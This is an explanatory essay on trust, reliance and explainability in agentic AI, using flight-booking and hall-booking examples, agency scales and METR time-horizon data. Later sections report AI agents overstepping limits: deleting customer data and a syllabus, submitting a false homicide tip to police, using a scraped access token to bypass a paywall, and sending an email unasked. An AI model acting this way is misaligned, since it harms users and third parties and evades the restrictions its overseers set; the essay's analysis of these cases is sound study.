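# Agentic AI, human trust and explainability

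## What trust, reliance and explanation mean

An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with limited supervision. People use agents to write software, search the web, send messages and spend money. Researchers who study trust in agents ask when a person has good grounds to let one act, while those who study explainability ask how to make an agent's behaviour understandable to the people who depend on it. Both questions matter when someone hands over work to an agent and cannot check all of it.

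Suppose the treasurer of a small choir asks an agent to find a cheaper hall for the spring concert, book it and cancel the old booking. The agent compares eleven halls, goes through their terms and fills in a form. Before cancelling, it displays an "Approve" button and two lines of text saying that the new hall seats as many people and saves £300. The treasurer has read none of the terms. The old hall may keep the deposit, and the new one may have no piano. She needs grounds for letting the agent go ahead, but if she gets them by redoing the whole search, she has gained little from handing it over. She also has to judge more than the agent's facts. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out that the user of a system that acts must also judge whether it should take the action at all.

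Most current agents run on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again, repeating this to build up an answer. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts them, first to make the model's predictions fit enormous quantities of writing, then to favour responses that people or automatic tests score highly. In an agent, some of the resulting text consists of commands, such as to search the web or send an email, which other software carries out. No programmer writes a rule for ranking one hall above another. The ranking depends on numbers spread across the model that are also involved in everything else it can do, and an engineer could not find the reason for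 it just by reading them. So the treasurer cannot look up the reason for the cancellation as she might look up the formula in a spreadsheet cell. The two lines on her screen are more output from the same function, and may not match what drove the choice.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The usual definition of trust comes from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman were partly interested in self-managed teams, where a supervisor can no longer watch everyone and trust has to replace supervision.

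The definition centers on vulnerability to another party, so it excludes some things that look like trust. A farmer who plants a field takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because the weather is not a party. An employee whose boss always punishes the bearer of bad news can predict what the boss will do, but does not trust the boss with bad news and keeps quiet. Trust is also specific to a task. Mayer and colleagues answer the question "Do you trust them?" with "trust them to do what?" The treasurer might trust the agent to compare prices but not to judge acoustics.

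Reliance is behaviour, in this case whether the treasurer presses "Approve". In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person acts if her trust is greater than the risk she sees in the situation. With the same trust in the agent, the treasurer may therefore approve a £20 booking and refuse a £2,000 one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do. A tired treasurer may press "Approve" with no particular confidence in the result. This matters for interpreting experiments, because questionnaires measure trust while click logs measure reliance, and one can't be substituted for the other.

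Trustworthiness, unlike trust and reliance, is a property of the agent. It is the agent's capacity to do what a person trusts it to do, and people may trust an agent that lacks it or fail to trust one that has it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as warranted if trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the system can do would change how far the person trusts it. If the treasurer's confidence comes from an attractive interface, an engineer could make the agent much worse at booking halls without changing her confidence. Her trust would then be unwarranted even if the agent happened to be good. Researchers could test for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, degrading or improving the system, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

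### What trust in automation rests on

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed decades of research on people working with autopilots, process plants and other automated equipment. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they sort the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the automation does and has done, and how reliably. If the agent has booked six halls for the treasurer without trouble, she has some information about its performance. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation, such as whether the agent considers cancellation fees before it ranks halls by price. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether they intended it for the present use. A system designed for booking flights may do badly with concert halls, and one from a listings company may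 favour halls that pay commission.

These headings correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues think people look for in one another. The match is loosest between purpose and benevolence because, in Lee and See's view, automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. People also use one kind of information to guess at another, such as the method from the results or the results from the stated purpose. In one experiment that Lee and See review, operators who had a written description of the automation's purpose placed considerable trust in that purpose from the start. A product page could presumably do the same for an agent. Trust tends to be sturdy when it rests on several kinds of information but can collapse quickly when it rests on only one.

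### Why more trust is not always better

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the task. Both too much and too little trust have done damage. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Overreliance means accepting an agent's work or action when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. As an example of overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who filed a court brief containing six language-model-generated citations to cases that did not exist. They also count it as overreliance when a person delegates a task she should have kept.

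Suppose that over a few years the treasurer receives 100 pieces of work from her agent, and 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | She accepts the work | She rejects the work |
|---|---|---|
| **The work is right (80)** | 72: sound reliance | 8: underreliance |
| **The work is wrong (20)** | 14: overreliance | 6: errors caught |

Her detection rate, the share of the agent's errors that she catches, is 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent. If she came to trust the agent so much that she approved everything, she would no longer reject eight good pieces of work, but all 20 bad ones would go through. By a simple count she would improve, making 80 correct decisions instead of 78. But if redoing a good piece of work costs the choir £10 and a bad one that slips through costs £30, the cost of her mistakes would rise from £500 to £600. If she distrusted the agent so much that she rejected everything, her mistakes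 would cost £800.

She would do better if she placed her trust more accurately. In the table she accepts 86 pieces of work. If those 86 were the 80 good ones and only six of the bad, she would be no more trusting overall, and her mistakes would cost £180. So a person's trust can match an agent's average reliability fairly well while she still misses most of its errors. Jacovi and colleagues make a related point with a model that is right only half the time. If an explanation reveals that the model does better on some kinds of case than on others, the user can anticipate when it is likely to be right, even though its accuracy has not changed. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends less on its general performance than on whether the user can see what separates its good cases from its bad ones.

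### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

Many philosophers would object to talk of trusting an AI agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most of them see trust as a kind of reliance with something added. A common way to identify the addition comes from Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. Suppose a colleague walks past a lecturer's door at five to twelve every day, and the lecturer uses this as her signal to go and teach. If the colleague stays at home one day, the lecturer has no grounds for complaint, but she would if the colleague had promised to knock.

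Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses this distinction to argue that AI systems are not the kind of thing anyone can trust. He illustrates it with a borrowed example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears the law. They can rely on him, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it, but argues that it cannot betray them because it feels no goodwill towards them and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) similarly argues that a robot may disappoint people, because it malfunctions or because they overrated it, but that betrayal requires an intention.

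Ryan's best reason is the practical one that calling the machine trustworthy, he argues, shifts responsibility away from the people who make and deploy it. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, the manufacturer should not be able to plead that the car was acting on its own. Ryan had narrow, single-purpose systems in mind and set general ones aside as speculative. Present-day agents do a much wider range of work, but his argument still applies. An agent that can do most of a treasurer's paperwork still cannot refund a lost deposit, so someone else should be responsible for refunding it.

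On the other side, Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that philosophers have missed a form of trust, which is to rely on something while putting its reliability out of mind. Climbers trust a rope in this sense when they stop thinking about whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it at every step, and so does not trust it. Nguyen accepts that betrayal is the mark of trust, but argues that objects can betray us in the way that a shaking hand or a failing memory can, because we had made the object part of our own functioning and it failed. One might object that our anger is meant for the manufacturer. Nguyen replies that what matters about an old rope is the wear on that particular rope, and that the builders of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work internally.

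Nguyen offers this as a second form of trust alongside trust between people, so it conflicts less with Ryan's view than it seems to. It is also the form most relevant to agents, because people worry that someone who delegates a task will stop checking it. On either view, a treasurer who checks every step does not trust the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them.

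The contractual account of Jacovi and colleagues falls between these positions. A contract here is a stated or unstated understanding of what an AI system will do, such as "don't discriminate by race" or "don't book a hall without a piano". A person trusts the system to keep a contract if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it won't. The system needs no goodwill, and the obligation falls on the developer. Jacovi and colleagues decline to call this mere reliance because people attribute intentions to AI systems. That is a good reason for psychologists to study the attitude as trust, but it does little to answer Ryan, who would say that such people have misplaced their trust.

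The idea of trust as a contract goes back to the philosopher Katherine Hawley, for whom trusting someone means believing that she has a commitment and relying on her to meet it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) adopts this definition and argues that the word "honesty" applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, because honesty is tied to trust and not to mere reliance. It adds that the social role of AI systems is underspecified, so it is unclear what norms apply to them. It is also unclear whose understanding defines the contract, since a user may assume one that no developer had in mind. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) tries to derive the missing standard from the system's function. As Choi summarises their view in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, an AI system has an obligation to do what its makers designed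 it for, and is trustworthy if it is strongly enough disposed to do it. That works better for a system with one job than for an agent that will attempt almost any task.

Much of this dispute is about who is responsible for harm, and Ryan seems right that it has to be people. Researchers can still study trust as an attitude, which exists whether or not its object deserves it. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to trust in a party "who is perceived to act and react with volition", so a treasurer's trust in her AI agent qualifies if she thinks the agent makes decisions, whatever happens inside the machine.

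### Explanation, transparency and interpretability

One common proposal for giving people like the treasurer better grounds is to have the system explain itself. Writers often use "explanation", "transparency" and "interpretability" interchangeably. An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced an output or took an action. Transparency is openness about the system and its use, including what its makers trained it on, how they tested it and what it is doing now. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the system's workings by examining them directly.

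Any of these can occur without the others. A company could publish every test result it has, and the treasurer might still not know why one hall was ranked above another. A decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer, is interpretable if it fits on a page, even if nobody writes an explanation of it. The two lines above the "Approve" button are an explanation even if they are false.

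## What makes an AI system agentic

The choir treasurer's agent had gone through dozens of steps before she saw two lines of text and an "Approve" button. Agents produce such steps by repeating a short cycle, which is easier to follow in a smaller task. A traveller with a ticket from Lisbon to Munich on Thursday evening finds that she has to stay the night. She gives an agent access to her airline account and saved bank card and types: "Move my Thursday flight to Friday morning, for at most 80 euros."

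### The agent loop

The scaffold is the software that carries out the language model's commands. It first gives the model the traveller's instruction and a list of tools, which are programs the model can trigger by writing a command in an agreed format. This agent has tools for reading a booking, searching for flights, requesting a price and paying.

The model usually writes a plan first, in this case to look up the booking, find the Friday flights, work out what each would cost and change the ticket. Then it writes a command. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result, or observation, to the end of the text. The model runs again on the longer text and writes its next command, which may follow the plan or depart from it. The first four steps might go like this:

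| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the booking | Thursday 18:40, one checked bag included. A change costs €35 plus any difference in fare. |
| 2 | Search for flights on Friday before noon | 06:15 for €20 more, 09:40 for €38 more, 11:30 for €60 more |
| 3 | Request the full price of the 09:40 | €73, but the new fare does not include a checked bag. A bag costs €25. |
| 4 | Request the full price of the 06:15 with a bag | €80 |

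The change fee brings the 11:30 to €95, which is too much, so after the second step the agent tries the 09:40. The third observation shows that the 09:40 costs €98 with a bag, which is also too much. The instruction no longer determines what the agent should do, because the traveller could take the 06:15 with her bag for exactly €80 or the 09:40 without it for €73. She might well prefer to leave the bag behind and sleep later.

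Suppose the agent pays for the 06:15. The airline's confirmation comes back as a fifth observation, and the model writes a closing message: "Your flight is now on Friday at 06:15. The change cost €80." The scaffold then stops because the message contains no command. A scaffold can also end a run that exceeds a limit on time or text, or pause a run until the traveller answers a question.

An agent's state is whatever carries over from one step to the next. Part of it is the accumulated text, which serves as working memory because the adjustable numbers inside the model don't change during the run. If the text grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold has to shorten it, and a detail such as the checked bag may be lost. The rest of the state is in the outside world. Once the agent has paid for the Thursday seat, that seat is taken, and every later step has to account for the purchase.

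### Why agentic is a matter of degree

The airline probably also uses simpler AI, perhaps a classifier that sorts customers' emails into refunds, changes and complaints. It gives each email one label, and the label has no effect on which email comes next. A chatbot that only answers questions could tell the traveller about the change fee and recommend the 09:40, but overlook her bag. She would then have to open the airline's website herself, where she might notice that the price left out the bag. The chatbot's mistake can cost her money only if she acts on it, while the agent can make the same mistake and charge her card itself.

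There is no sharp line between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot with a search tool can already look up Friday's flights and use the results to decide what to do next. With a user's login it can read their booking, and with their card it can pay. Older definitions don't draw a sharp line either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes seven definitions, including one from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook that counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat.

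Researchers at OpenAI therefore built degree into their definition. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit and colleagues define "agenticness", as Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, quote them, as how far a system is able to "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". The definition has four components:

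- Goal complexity. The errand would be more complex if the traveller also had a connecting train and a hotel to rearrange.
- Environmental complexity. One airline's website is a simpler environment than several websites with different rules and currencies.
- Adaptability. The agent needed some of this when the bag turned out to cost extra.
- Independent execution. This depends on how much of the errand the agent can complete without the traveller's help.

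Each of these can vary while the others stay the same. In another passage that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, Shavit and colleagues say that nobody has specified an agentic system's behaviour in advance. This separates the flight agent from a recorded script that clicks the same buttons every time. The script could also change a ticket, but it couldn't handle the missing bag unless its programmer had planned for that problem.

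### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The last column shows the flight agent's approximate level on each scale.

| Dimension | A low level | The highest level | The flight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: acting without outside direction | A.1: does one automated task, and a person directly oversees the rest | A.5: does every task without oversight | A.3 if it asks before paying, A.4 if it does not |
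| Efficacy: perceiving and changing its environment | E.0: can only observe | E.5: has comprehensive control of a physical environment | E.3 |
| Goal complexity: how intricate a goal it can pursue | GC.1: pursues a single goal fairly directly | GC.5: can also generate goals of its own | GC.3 |
| Generality: the range of tasks it can do | G.1: masters one task, such as a single game | G.5: does every human cognitive task | G.3 |

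The flight agent reaches GC.3 for goal complexity because it breaks the errand into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly. The price limit makes its goal more complex, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count "achieve X without letting Y happen" as more complex than "achieve X". The agent gets G.3 for generality, assuming it runs on a general model that could also translate a letter or write a program. If the airline offered the same model only as a rebooking tool, its generality would be lower.

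Efficacy is harder to place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base it on how much an agent can change and whether its environment is simulated, physical or "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people). An agent that pays an airline does not fit any of these environments well, because it makes the payment without going through a person or acting on a physical object. E.3 seems fair, because that level covers a limited set of actions in the physical world, and a payment, like a physical action, is hard to undo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy levels only as a heuristic, but the gap matters because many current agents act directly on accounts, files and websites.

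The scales are more useful for showing that agents can't be ranked in a single order. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with tools, on autonomy (A.4 against A.3) but lower on generality (G.2 against G.3). AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is more autonomous than the original ChatGPT but has less effect on the world because it can only change the position on a board. A profile also describes a system as deployed, so the same model gets a different profile when a developer adds a tool or a memory.

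### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, concentrate on autonomy and grade it by the role that remains for the user. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. To show that developers can choose the level, they take one imaginary agent, hold its model, tools and environment fixed, and describe how it would handle the same research request at each of five levels. The flight errand can go through the same five:

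1. The user is an operator. The traveller looks for flights herself, and the agent suggests a search or summarises the fare rules when she wants it to.
2. The user is a collaborator. The agent compares fares while she checks her calendar, and she can take over its part at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work but asks about her preferences, for instance whether she would give up the bag for a later flight.
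4. The user is an approver. The agent settles on the 06:15 and contacts her only if it gets stuck or needs her consent to something consequential, such as the payment.
5. The user is an observer. The agent does everything, and she can read its log or switch it off but cannot otherwise intervene.

The choir treasurer's agent worked at the fourth level. The step from consultant to approver matters a good deal for trust. At the third level, the traveller learns that she has a choice between the bag and the sleep, but at the fourth she may see only the 06:15 and a button to approve it, so she can approve it without finding out about the 09:40.

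Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is separate from capability and from agency, which they understand as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency but is highly autonomous if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Users can also influence the level of autonomy, since a fourth-level agent may let them list in advance which actions need approval.

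Feng and colleagues are right about the parts of the design that the scaffold can enforce. A developer can block the payment tool until the traveller presses a button, and the block will hold however capable the model is. Other parts depend on the model's judgement, and they acknowledge that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the flight agent does not treat giving up a bag as consequential, it will give up the bag without asking, and the traveller will be an observer for that decision, whatever level the developer intended.

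The proposed test for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator runs the agent without a user's help, then gradually adds help until the agent passes a set of tasks, and assigns the autonomy level based on how much help it needed. A better model would therefore get a higher level even if its developer hadn't changed when it consults people. The test is useful for measuring how much autonomy an agent could handle, but a developer may have good reason to allow it less.

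### Defining agents by their use in organisations

Benthall and Clark think that definitions of this kind miss what is new. In their view, "agentic AI" is now a way of delivering software, comparable to the programs that companies rent over the internet. Organisations use it to deploy multi-step applications internally or between themselves and their customers. A robot that explored the deep sea by itself and collected unknown species would be autonomous and work in a difficult environment, but it would not be agentic AI in the sense that businesses use. Benthall and Clark are also unimpressed by "multi-agent systems", many of which divide a job among several calls to a language model much as a programmer divides a program into subroutines. They argue that this division alone does not affect responsibility or the system's goals.

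Benthall and Clark are mainly concerned with how anyone can know that such a system works. A language model learns from general data, which does not include a particular company's private rules or what its customers expect. Good results on general tests therefore cannot show that the finished application does what its users need, so the company has to test that itself. Benthall and Clark add that once a company has specified its goals well enough to test for them, it may find that a smaller, more interpretable program works as well as the language model.

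Recent evidence supports the point about testing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Their definition, though, is both too wide and too narrow. It allows ordinary optimisation methods to replace the language model, so a payroll system that repeats the same ten steps every month might count as agentic even if its programmers laid down every choice it makes. The treasurer's agent might not count, because a choir isn't really an enterprise. The definition also excludes the deep-sea robot, which makes many unchecked decisions, so trust matters as much for it as for any office software. It seems better to define agents by what they do, as Shavit and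 colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do, and to test them in the setting where people will use them, as Benthall and Clark advise.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives METR's results for public models. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, which suggests that the best agents were near or past that length. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Their update added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon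 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also notes that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot.

A time horizon is a measure of difficulty in units of human working time. To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has this form:

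P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 16 hours, or two working days. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the agent itself would typically work for much less than 16 hours.

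The trend is more certain than any single figure. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents a much smaller gain in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

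Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. If that ratio still held, a 16-hour horizon on software would shrink to between 10 and 24 minutes for an agent clicking through an airline's website. Models have improved since January and the ratio may have too, but a figure for software clearly does not apply to the traveller's errand.

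Models are also weak at work that calls for judgement. The November update included some tasks of this kind, and models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Someone deciding which tasks to hand over to an agent will usually want much better than an even chance of success. If we assume for simplicity that β is 1, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 per cent chance on tasks of up to 4 hours, and a 98 per cent chance only on tasks of up to about 20 minutes. According to METR's note, a task is not worth automating below 98 per cent if reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify. METR adds that estimating horizons at 99 per cent or above would require far larger and better sets of tasks.

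A user also cannot tell from a task's length alone whether an agent will complete it. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. As of January, METR's tasks also involved no back-and-forth with a person, so the horizons did not measure whether an agent would stop to ask about the bag.

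## Why delegating many steps calls for more trust

When the traveller asks an agent to change her flight, she relies on every step it takes between her instruction and its final message. She sees almost none of those steps, and by the time the message arrives, the agent has already charged her card. A longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong, do things she can't undo, and make choices she never hears about.

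### Errors accumulate over a run

Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, one wrong step ruins the errand, and success at one step has no bearing on success at the others. The chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is then p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = p^n

The flight change took five commands, including the payment. If each step had a 98 per cent chance of succeeding, the whole change would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Rearranging a train and a hotel as well might bring the errand to 12 steps, and it would then succeed 78 per cent of the time. An errand of 50 steps would succeed only 36 per cent of the time. *AgentRewind* (2026) starts from the same observation, that a low chance of error per step adds up to a high risk of failure over a long run.

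But an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. If it repairs 80 per cent of its errors, only 0.4 per cent of its steps leave a lasting mistake, and the 50-step errand succeeds 82 per cent of the time. The repair rate matters a great deal on long errands and very little on short ones:

| Steps | No repair | Repairs 25% of errors | Repairs 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 93% | 98% |
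| 12 | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| 50 | 36% | 47% | 82% |

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, reports that when older models tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, they did not reliably improve it and sometimes made it worse. In one comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 per cent of its own errors, while the strongest model corrected 16.7 per cent. The strongest model made far fewer errors, so the ones it did make were presumably harder to spot. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and its figures can't be applied to current agents, but the weakness seems to have persisted. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark from the same year on which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere.

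Agents get outside feedback, but it helps with some mistakes more than others. If the flight agent types an impossible date, the airline's website rejects it and the agent tries again. But the website will accept a booking even if the agent has overlooked that the new fare doesn't include the bag, so the agent gets no sign that it made a mistake.

The steps of a real run are not independent either. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake can stay in an agent's working state, where later steps treat it as correct. Suppose the agent misreads the original booking and records that the traveller has no checked bag. Every price it then looks up is accurate for a passenger without a bag, so it books the 09:40 for €73 and writes a closing message that makes sense. Because everything the agent finds later is consistent with the mistake, the agent is less likely to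 correct it, and a person reading the result will have trouble seeing it. The p^n calculation doesn't change, since it already counts the errand as a failure from the first mistake.

The formula p^n can also underestimate how often an agent succeeds. METR found that an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length, so failures seem to cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of all 50-step errands and gets 96 per cent of steps right on the other half. It still averages 98 per cent per step, but it completes 56 per cent of the errands instead of the 36 per cent that p^n predicts. This shouldn't reassure the traveller much unless she knows which kind of errand she has, because the agent completes only 13 per cent of the harder ones.

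### Effects that come before anyone looks

An agent's mistake may already have taken effect by the time anyone reads about it. If the traveller finds out on Thursday night that she would have preferred the 09:40, she has to pay the airline another change fee.

*AgentRewind* offers a partial remedy by letting an agent return to an earlier point in its run and try another route. This system raised success rates on long tasks with several models. Rewinding works well for what the scaffold controls, such as the accumulated text or files with saved copies, but it can't recall an email or recover a seat that an airline has since sold to someone else.

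Agents can also act too quickly for a person to intervene. According to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, an agent erased three months of customer data at a company called PocketOS in nine seconds in April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed him. Whoever was at fault, a supervisor watching the screen would hardly have had time to understand what was happening, so a safeguard would have had to block the command before it ran.

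The size of the loss depends on what the agent can access, which may have little to do with what the user asked for. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that an agent running on Claude was given this harmless task and deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes. In a message afterwards, the agent blamed the deletion on its own "carelessness".

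### Gaps in the instructions

The traveller's instruction didn't mention her bag or how early she was willing to get up, because she didn't know she would have to compromise on one of them. Nobody knew until the agent's third step. She could have written a longer instruction, but to cover everything she would have had to foresee every choice the agent would face. The more steps an errand has, the more of these choices the agent makes at its own discretion.

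Instructions can have gaps even when specialists write them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models during tests and internal work. In July, Anthropic had one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police form for tips. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not bar it from filling in and sending forms. Claude submitted the form, in which it wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description"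 near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, it was following its instructions where most people would have known to stop. If the ban on submitting anything destructive already covered a false murder tip, as it arguably did, then the instructions depended on the model's judgement of what counts as destructive, which is the same kind of discretion the flight agent has over the bag.

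Anthropic's own supervision also missed the tip for 72 days, from 18 July, when the model sent it, until 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police, who found it in the website's records. Luckily for Anthropic, little harm came of the tip as a result.

Other cases in Anthropic's report are harder to blame on an incomplete instruction. While working on a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* appears to describe the same case and identifies the data as total vote counts from Georgia. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence",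 meaning that a model which can't complete a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Better wording might have prevented the false tip, but it is less clear that it would have helped here, since the model went around a restriction that was already in place. Both cases come from Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so we can't infer from them how often agents do such things for ordinary users.

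People may mind this kind of thing even when the agent does its work well. *Assistant or Actor?* asked whether users regret an agent's errors or its acting beyond its authority. Twenty computer science undergraduates each did five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can send messages and change files. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions and wrote down what had been most confusing or risky. These are the average ratings:

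| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this, and 18 wrote that they wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. The students understood what the agent had done, so the researchers distinguish their reaction from the "automation surprise" of airline pilots, who were sometimes confused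 when cockpit systems did something correct but unexpected.

The researchers expected the assignment check to matter most to students, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file for a grade, but the check produced hardly any demand for approval. The agent only named the likely final version, and the student could look at it before submitting. The email, however, had reached another person, and nobody could take it back.

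The researchers conclude that regret came from overstepped authority and not from errors, but their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. The students had told the agent to draft and send an email, so sending it went beyond what they would have allowed if asked, but not beyond their instructions. One student acknowledged this and still thought there should be a guardrail, because they might have wanted to edit the email first. The schedule is a clearer example of overstepping, since 8 of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a file nobody had asked for. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may have been about its quality. All the students did the tasks in the same order with the same agent, and asking about the riskiest part of a task invites complaints. Still, the demand for approval was so much higher for sending the email than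 for anything else that these flaws are unlikely to explain all of it.

### What the agent has seen and the user has not

By the end of the run, the agent's text includes the price of the 09:40 with and without a bag, while the traveller has a confirmation for the 06:15. Economists study arrangements like this as the principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, gives work to another, the agent, who knows or does things the principal can't observe. The word "agent" here has its older sense of someone who acts for someone else, such as an estate agent. A woman selling her house can't easily tell whether her estate agent recommends an offer because it is good or because he wants to be finished. With a 2 per cent commission, holding out for another £10,000 would earn him only £200, which may not be worth three more weeks of viewings.

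The traveller faces what economists call hidden information and hidden action. The agent found the 09:40 flight, but she does not know about it, so it is hidden information. She also cannot see how thoroughly the agent searched, which is hidden action. It might have priced every flight on Friday morning or stopped at the first one for €80 or less, and its closing message could be the same either way.

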